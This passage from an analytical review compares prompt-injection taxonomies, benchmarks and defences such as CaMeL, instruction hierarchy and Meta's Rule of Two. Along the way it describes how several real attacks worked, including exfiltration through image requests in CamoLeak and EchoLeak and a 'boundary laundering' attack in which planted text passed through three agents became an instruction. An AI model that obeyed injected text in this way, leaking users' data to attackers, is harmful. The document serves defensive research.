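Based on the published totals, the model and the author agreed on 767 class labels. The model alone assigned another 33, and the author alone assigned another nine. Counting both sets of labels, 1,534 of 1,576 matched, a score of 0.97. For techniques, the finer categories within each class, the score was 0.92.

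Instruction manipulation, which applies to almost every text, inflates the score only slightly. Without that class, the model still scores about 0.96.

Exact matches are less common. The model and the author chose the same set of classes for 87% of the texts, but the same set of techniques for only 56%. The model also found obfuscation in 110 texts, compared with the author's 100, and social engineering in 142, compared with the author's 131. The labels are good enough for comparing classes, but less reliable for studying a single technique.

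With only one human labeller, who also helped design the classes, none of these figures shows whether two outsiders would agree.

### Agreement on other schemes

Labellers tend to agree less as categories get finer. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker guided by a taxonomy of wordings, reports how closely three annotators agreed. The annotators were apparently runs of a language model. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number that either assigned, was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques. For instance, all three called one very simple text a plain command but disagreed about which of two sub-techniques it used.

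An attack's goal can be harder to label than its wording. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted jailbreak prompts into categories such as phishing, keylogging and malware. Their overall agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.053 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of categories. Agreement was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as keylogging, but 0.37 for malware.

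Human labellers agreed closely on a simpler question in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection. Three people judged whether an agent had complied with an injection, recognised and refused it, or done neither, with a kappa of 0.851. Because they were labelling the agent's behaviour, this doesn't show that people would agree on how an attack was worded or what it was for.

Some disagreements come from the definitions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect injections on nine dimensions, each with two options. Chang and colleagues compared labels from four models with human reference labels on 1,049 attacks, including 95 from a public competition. One difficult dimension was whether an injection is on the same topic as the user's task. If the user asks for a flight and the injection asks for a hotel booking, both concern travel, but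 Chang and colleagues count them as different topics. They suggest that companies set such boundaries for their own applications. This is sensible, but it would make figures from different companies harder to compare.

### Combinations of classes

The table shows how often the model assigned each PIAtlas class. The last column gives the LLMail-Inject figures adjusted for differences between the model's labels and the first author's.

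| Class | Thirteen benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | LLMail-Inject, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 63% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 59% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 13% |

About 62% of the benchmark templates belong to two or more classes. The share is this high because almost every template gives an order, which counts as instruction manipulation, so one other feature is enough to put it in a second class.

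The competition entries are better evidence that attackers combine methods. About 77% of them belong to at least three classes, so a scheme that allowed only one label per attack would omit at least two classes for each of those entries.

### Attacks on a defended assistant

In LLMail-Inject, participants tried to make the assistant use its email tool, and could change their attacks after seeing how the defences responded. The defences included classifiers that look for injections, a method of marking outside text as data, a check for whether the model had drifted from the user's task, and a language model used as a judge.

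Structural spoofing (text that imitates the system's own formatting) was more than twice as common here as in the benchmarks, and obfuscation was more than ten times as common. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour methods that benchmarks underrepresent. This is plausible, since attackers have a reason to avoid plain English orders when a classifier has been trained on them.

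The difference in social engineering is much less certain because it depends heavily on one benchmark. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five kinds of wrapper with 400 tool names, and the model labelled almost none of them as social engineering. Without them, the share of benchmark templates that use social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, not far below the competition's adjusted 59%. The other two differences remain, with structural spoofing falling slightly to about 32% and obfuscation rising only to about 9%.

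The competition figures also combine all the first-phase scenarios and levels of defence, so they can't show whether, for example, participants turned to obfuscation because of the classifiers or would have used it anyway. Because of how the organisers released the data, the sample over-represents emails that got the assistant to use its email tool.

Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions in PICorpus achieved their objective. A wording could be common because it worked and others copied it, or because it kept failing and participants kept adjusting it. Researchers would need to compare success rates for each class under the same defence to tell which explanation is right.

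### The comparison of 44 schemes

Structural spoofing is also the class that other taxonomies mention least. Damianakis and Psounis took 1,488 categories from 44 schemes, and only about half of those categories describe construction. Only eight of the 29 schemes in their main table have a category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS is one of them, but NIST and OWASP are not.

A team that tested every category in NIST's or OWASP's list could still miss a method found in three-quarters of the competition templates. But neither organisation set out to list the ways attacks are worded, and it would be just as fair to criticise PIAtlas for having no category for data theft.

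Damianakis and Psounis's work is a preprint, and they judged other people's schemes by an axis of their own. Their finding that no category needed a seventh class is also weaker evidence than the number 1,488 makes it seem.

One reason is that they could assign a category to several classes. They placed "mixed technique", from a scheme called Attack Atlas, under any of the six, and "cognitive manipulation", from the security company HiddenLayer, under any of five. Categories this broad could hardly reveal a gap. The schemes also borrow from one another. Attack Atlas takes its 40 kinds of persuasion from another scheme in the comparison, so the 1,488 categories aren't all independent chances to find something new.

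### Gaps in benchmarks

The benchmarks researchers often use to test agent defences cover two to four of the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates contain it. By this standard, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent cover two classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. AgentDojo has only 36 templates, and it counts as covering obfuscation because three of them contain it.

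None of the four contains scenario framing. If an agent resists every attack in AgentDojo, we still don't know what it would do if an email claimed that the agent was in a simulation.

Attacks of the same class may have little else in common when they come from different benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis used an encoder, a model that places similar texts close together, to group benchmark templates without using their labels. Two templates from the same benchmark shared a group 98% of the time if they had the same set of techniques and 39% of the time if they didn't. Templates from different benchmarks with the same set of techniques shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The groups therefore mostly reflected each benchmark's style. A filter trained to spot one benchmark's fake system messages might miss another's for the same reason.

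Chang and colleagues also found gaps, using quite different categories. Their nine dimensions include whether the injection is hidden from the user, whether it takes effect only under a stated condition, and whether it changes what the agent remembers. They checked nine benchmarks for pairs of properties, such as an injection that is both hidden and conditional. The dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 in total. Of these, 19 (13%) appeared in none of the benchmarks, including 15 of the 36 combinations (42%) of two less common properties.

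Damianakis and Psounis treat LLMail-Inject as a rich source of unusual wordings. Chang and colleagues report that it contains 208,095 unique attacks but classify it as only four scenarios, because participants had few goals to pursue. A benchmark can therefore have varied wording but cover few scenarios, and its size doesn't indicate how varied it is in either respect.

To see whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo attacks, all of which failed against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence. They had another model rewrite each attack so that it was conditional, matched the user's topic, and aimed to change content rather than the choice of tools. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded. This is a good sign that the gaps hide real weaknesses, but the success rate could only go up, since they chose Luna partly because it had resisted every original. They also didn't test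 rewrites that kept the original properties, so rewriting alone could explain some of the increase.

### Thirteen disclosed attacks

Damianakis and Psounis also labelled thirteen attacks on real products that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, and none used more than three classes. Structural spoofing appeared in five, or six if we include published variants. Obfuscation appeared in only one, or two with variants, though it was common in the competition.

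Many of these attacks depended more on how the text arrived, or how the data left, than on clever wording. In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the attacker put an instruction in a pull request, inside a comment that reviewers couldn't see. The instruction was to answer with one image for each letter of the data being stolen. Each image came from a different web address, so the requests for them spelled out the data. In an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, the attacker wrote a command that looked like a web address but wasn't a valid one. When a user entered it in the address bar, the browser treated it as the user's own request.

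Attackers often hid the text, but usually from people rather than from the model. PIAtlas counts hiding text from people as delivery, which partly explains why so few of the incidents are labelled as obfuscation.

The delivery method wasn't always sophisticated. In another attack on Atlas, the instruction was in plain view on a web page. EchoLeak needed both an unusual way of getting data out of Copilot and wording that got past Microsoft's classifiers. Measuring how much each part contributed would require changing one at a time and rerunning the attack. We also can't tell how common each method is from thirteen published cases, most of which involve systems connected to tools.

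### Injections on the open web

The web has a different mix of injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, drawn from its scan of 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources. Two researchers sorted the prompts by goal, creating the categories as they went and allowing several goals per prompt. They resolved disagreements by discussion, which probably improved the final labels but doesn't show how often they initially agreed.

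| Goal | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote something or influence its reputation | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many disclosed attacks on products mainly aim to steal data, but data theft is almost absent here. Most injections targeted programs that collect web pages, and many came from site owners who didn't want their material collected. Whether an instruction not to train on a page counts as an attack depends on whose intentions the classification scheme treats as legitimate.

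Khodayari and colleagues also had a language model check the prompts for eight techniques, then reviewed its labels. Nearly every injection told the target model to abandon its task. Of the 8,894 injections meant to disrupt a system, 8,885 used this technique and only 126 used role-play. The researchers conclude that web injections vary more in purpose than in form.

The injections also came from only 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total. Damianakis and Psounis counted each template once, while the web study's table counts every copy. If a site owner puts one sentence on a thousand pages, the table counts a thousand injections where Damianakis and Psounis would count one template, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

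Just over half of the web injections were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. A person reviewing the displayed pages would miss them, however plainly they were worded.

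## Which distinctions have helped defenders?

A defence can fit a category in a taxonomy even if its designers never used the taxonomy. A company that stops its assistant from loading outside images has closed what McHugh calls the return channel, but its engineers may never have seen his model. To show that a distinction helped, researchers have to compare the same work done with and without it. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) did this with a taxonomy of jailbreaks. More often, researchers test a defence that depends on a distinction, such as the one between an email and the user's own message.

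These defences vary widely in cost. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, compares it with ten others on AgentDojo, the simulated environments that CAISI used in its hijacking tests. The table shows eight of the results.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 63.2% | 14.7% |
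| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| Tool filter | Gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need | 61.5% | 8.3% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a permissions policy | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| PIGuard | Screens outside text for injections | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the agent's plan before it reads outside text | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | Extracts a few requested fields from outside text and discards the rest | 64.4% | 0.8% |

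The developers of AgentSys ran these tests themselves, and their own system did best overall. They used one standard attack and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The overall pattern matters more than the exact figures. PIGuard and CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks with PIGuard and fewer than half as many with CaMeL.

### Ranking instructions by source

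OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. System messages rank first, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages and the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a set of acceptable replies that shrinks as the model goes down the ranking. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role. Then

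*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any replies remain, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user.

Taken literally, this rule would still let the model obey an instruction in tool output, which ranks last, as long as it didn't conflict with anything ranked higher. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot to put sensitive data in a web address, which didn't contradict anything the employee had typed. A developer would therefore also need a higher-ranking rule that the model must not follow any instructions in outside text.

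Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on thousands of possible conflicts between roles. A second model wrote the low-ranking message and revised it over several attempts to fool GPT-5-Mini, and a short program checked whether the reply followed the higher-ranking rule. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well just by refusing.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. When the retrained model also reviewed its own replies for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. Its scores on science and maths questions held steady, but its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on a set of chat questions fell from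 71% to 66%.

This is good evidence that developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, but weaker evidence about hijacked agents, because the attackers targeted rules such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a set format. On OpenAI's internal test of agent injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but the attacks in that test were fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the retrained one, the attacker's success rate climbed throughout the training.

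A developer who can't retrain a model can instead mark outside text (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching). Both are easy to add, but whether an injected instruction is followed still depends on the model. In the AgentDojo comparison, sandwiching halved the number of successful attacks, while spotlighting didn't reduce it. Guo and colleagues found that sandwiching helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but several such additions did little for the retrained model and some made it worse.

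### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses ordinary program code to enforce the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of giving an agent two models.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the other model summarise them and sends the summary to the colleague.
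2. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from outside. It can also check each tool call against a security policy, for example to stop private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the agent doesn't follow it, because the program has no such step and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The notes can still corrupt the summary. If the program chooses between actions based on what the notes contain, they can also affect which action it takes.

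The drawback is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before the tool returns any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. It also can't change the plan when the tool returns unexpected data.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using an adapted version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

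CaMeL improved security mostly on two older models. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never on GPT-5.5. For a company that uses GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a drawback and no measured benefit in these tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in a large competition. The best argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but a benchmark of familiar attacks can't measure how much that helps.

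### Why source is finer than direct and indirect

"Direct" and "indirect" describe how an attack enters a system as a whole, but CaMeL has to check text again each time one part of the system passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found an attack that exploits this.

In a system of three agents that all run the CaMeL defense, a user asks the orchestrating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator gets the data from a second agent, which reads it from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent follows the instruction, because both treat the database's contents as untrusted. But the orchestrator then includes the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message telling the third agent what to send. The third agent treats this message as its user's request, so it sends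 Julie the summary and emails the data to the attacker.

The attack is an indirect injection at every stage, so that label can't show where the protection failed. An analyst needs to know that text from the database became an instruction at the third agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests. In their revised design, agents pass outside text to one another through a separate channel, and the interpreter records where each value came from. No attacks succeeded against this version, but it lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

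The same distinction helps with a single model. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis summarise from vendors' documents, a user's message has some authority, but text quoted inside it has none. Under this ranking, the model should not follow hidden instructions in a web paragraph that a user pastes, a case that doesn't fit neatly into OWASP's definitions. The application still has to identify which words the user pasted, and an ordinary chat box doesn't record that.

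Ranking instructions by source also separates developers from users, whom the direct/indirect split treats alike. Their instructions can conflict even when no outside text is involved. After the retraining, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developers and users but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system messages and developers, a difference that a single score for direct attacks would have hidden.

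### Limiting what an injection can do

Other defenders assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit the damage. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of them can't be used for this kind of theft.

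Willison's evidence is a list of flaws in more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data left. The fixes show that blocking this route is practical, but not that the trifecta helped vendors choose it, because most of them came before he described the trifecta in June 2025.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule, and credits Willison as an inspiration. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

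- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule covers more than the trifecta because the third property includes actions such as deleting files or making payments, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

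Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or make it ask before it writes to anyone new. Each option limits the user in a different way, and the rule makes the choice between them explicit.

Meta supports the rule with reasoning and hypothetical examples instead of test results. The basic reasoning is sound, since an agent with no way to send data can't leak it, but it is hard to know whether an agent really lacks a property. Microsoft had stripped outside links from Copilot's replies, and EchoLeak still got data out through an image. Limiting an agent to trusted senders is also a weak guarantee. The Morris II worm spread through emails from infected assistants, so a malicious message could come from a close colleague. Meta acknowledges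 that designs which satisfy the rule can fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the most general case for limiting damage. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its permissions. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary one, but David C argues that they can't repair a language model in the same way. He therefore wants developers to put fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that they may need to give up using a language model for that job.

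He recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because the sender had no access to the company's files, but it would also stop the assistant from using those files to draft a reply. According to The Record, the person behind one such proposal acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

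OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives similar but less drastic advice. It recommends that security teams verify whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid login doesn't show which actions someone has authorised.

### Tests of permission limits

The documents that present the NCSC's argument and Meta's rule don't test them, but researchers have tested narrower limits on permissions. In the AgentDojo comparison, the tool filter and Progent each cut successful attacks by more than 70% and reduced the agent's task completion rate by two points or less.

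*INFUSE* reports much worse results for agents that work through a command line. It tested adaptations of Progent and of CaMeL's central principle, which is that the user's request sets a policy and outside text can't change it. Neither measurably improved security across five models. Progent also reduced completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. Only a defence built into the model itself made a measurable difference.

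The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The INFUSE version of CaMeL checked commands before they ran but left out most of the original design, and the benchmark's researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. A command line also makes permissions hard to define, because one tool can read, delete or send almost anything. AgentDojo has separate tools for reading a calendar and paying a bill, so a policy can allow one without the other.

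Someone also has to write the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a design that kept attack success at 0% on AgentDojo, even when the attacker could adapt. But each task in the experiment came with an ideal policy, which real users won't have.

An ideal policy is easiest to write when the user says exactly what to do. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, sorts tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. On the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, but most of the other results follow the same order. None of the major schemes has a field for how much the user leaves open, although a developer could use this distinction by having the agent ask for details before it opens any outside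 text.

### Classes of wording

Filters depend most directly on how attackers write injections. A filter is trained on example attacks, and it works on new ones to the extent that they resemble those examples.

*AutoDojo* shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. Its standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo then generated attacks against the protected agent, and 8.2% of them succeeded, a higher rate than the standard attack had achieved against the unprotected agent.

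David C particularly advises against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison is equally wary of commercial filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

Classes of wording are more plausibly useful for testing, since they can reveal gaps in a benchmark. Guo and colleagues held back attacks containing a fake system message, then used them to check that the retrained model could resist a method it wasn't trained on, which it did. PIAtlas would class these attacks as structural spoofing, but it came out seven months later, so the choice of test didn't depend on it.

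### Giving GPT-5 a taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a taxonomy can improve a defender's work. They asked 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, over several turns of conversation. They then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, by hand with a taxonomy of seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation.

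GPT-5's detection rate for jailbreaks rose from 65.9% to 78.0% when its prompt included the taxonomy. The same model was the judge both times, so the extra text in the prompt is the likely cause of the improvement.

It is less clear that these particular categories mattered. Any long explanation of how jailbreaks work might have helped, and a fair comparison would include a prompt of the same length that didn't sort the techniques into families. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using patterns from the students' attacks, so it may fit these conversations better than others. A stricter judge will catch more jailbreaks but also flag more innocent conversations, so a company would need to know the false alarm rate before copying the method.

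The result also concerns jailbreaks more than prompt injection. Three of the students' nine tasks would count as direct injections under many schemes: getting around rules in the system prompt, revealing a hidden word and extracting parts of the prompt. None of the tasks involved a poisoned email or web page.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can also change their wording, which is a more serious problem for any defence that relies on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed to get past each one. They combined automated searches with human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of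 the 12.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and sometimes full access to the model. Someone sending a single email to an unfamiliar company has neither, so the results are a better guide to whether a defence can be relied on than to how often it will fail in ordinary use. They still make it hard to trust detection rates measured on old attacks, including the 78.0% for GPT-5.

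The 12 defences included spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which both try to separate trusted text from untrusted text. That is the right distinction, but it was not enough because both methods rely on the model to apply it, and the attacker can influence the model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences which survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. For example, an attacker can rewrite an email in seconds, but can't easily make it arrive as the user's typed input. The results for CaMeL fit this argument, though the boundary-laundering attack shows that software can lose track of where a text came from even when the attacker does nothing to cause it.

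### Stages and components in security work

Security teams would mainly use stages and components to choose where to put controls, write incident reports and share intelligence about attackers. The evidence for these uses is mostly arguments and worked examples.

The argument for distinguishing control points is fairly strong. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an injection, so a team that logs failed tool calls might notice an attack in its early stages. Following this advice requires some notion of stages, but not necessarily the kill chain's seven. The vendors in Willison's list also acted at a particular stage, a late one, by blocking the route by which data could leave.

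McHugh's component model is meant for reports and intelligence. He proposes translating its records into STIX, a standard format that companies already use to share threat information.

One of his examples comes from an authorised test of a system where several agents manage customer accounts. The injection combined a message telling one agent that it was taking part in an approved diagnostic with a conventional database attack hidden in the customer number field. A detector for chat attacks and a detector for database attacks would each have caught only half of it. Recording the parts separately lets an analyst see the combination, at least when reading the report afterwards.

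McHugh also cites a precedent, the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a fake email is to recognise, based on its visible clues and how well its story suits the recipients. Without such a rating, a company running phishing exercises can't tell whether fewer clicks mean that its staff have improved or that the latest email was easier to spot. A similar rating would help with prompt injection, where a falling success rate could mean a better defence or weaker attacks. McHugh's form records components but doesn't turn them into a score.

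The MITRE ATLAS record of the Slack AI attack shows that analysts can report a real attack in stages, but it does not show that doing so helped anyone respond faster. Researchers could test whether structured records help analysts by giving one group plain-text descriptions of a set of incidents and another group structured records of the same incidents, then comparing how many related attacks each group finds.

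### The case for the plain split

The distinction between direct and indirect injection has obvious faults, but it is easy to teach. A developer only has to ask whether the user or someone else wrote the malicious text. The developer does not need to know how the model works or judge whether a sentence counts as social engineering or scenario framing.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection also tells a team whose content to distrust. Direct injection comes from the system's users, while indirect injection can come from anyone who can send the system an email, edit a document it retrieves or publish a page it might visit. For a tool that scores job applications, this includes the applicants, even though they never log in.

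Clear distinctions matter because basic misunderstandings are common. David C notes that many security professionals assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, and he puts awareness first among his recommendations. Willison says that developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing often ignore it, because they see that as the model vendor's problem. Learning about indirect injection corrects this mistake, because the victims are the developers' own users.

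The split is not enough when a system has several agents or a long-term memory, because text can pass between components many times after it enters. A team can still ask who could have written the text, but it needs to ask this every time one component passes the text to another.
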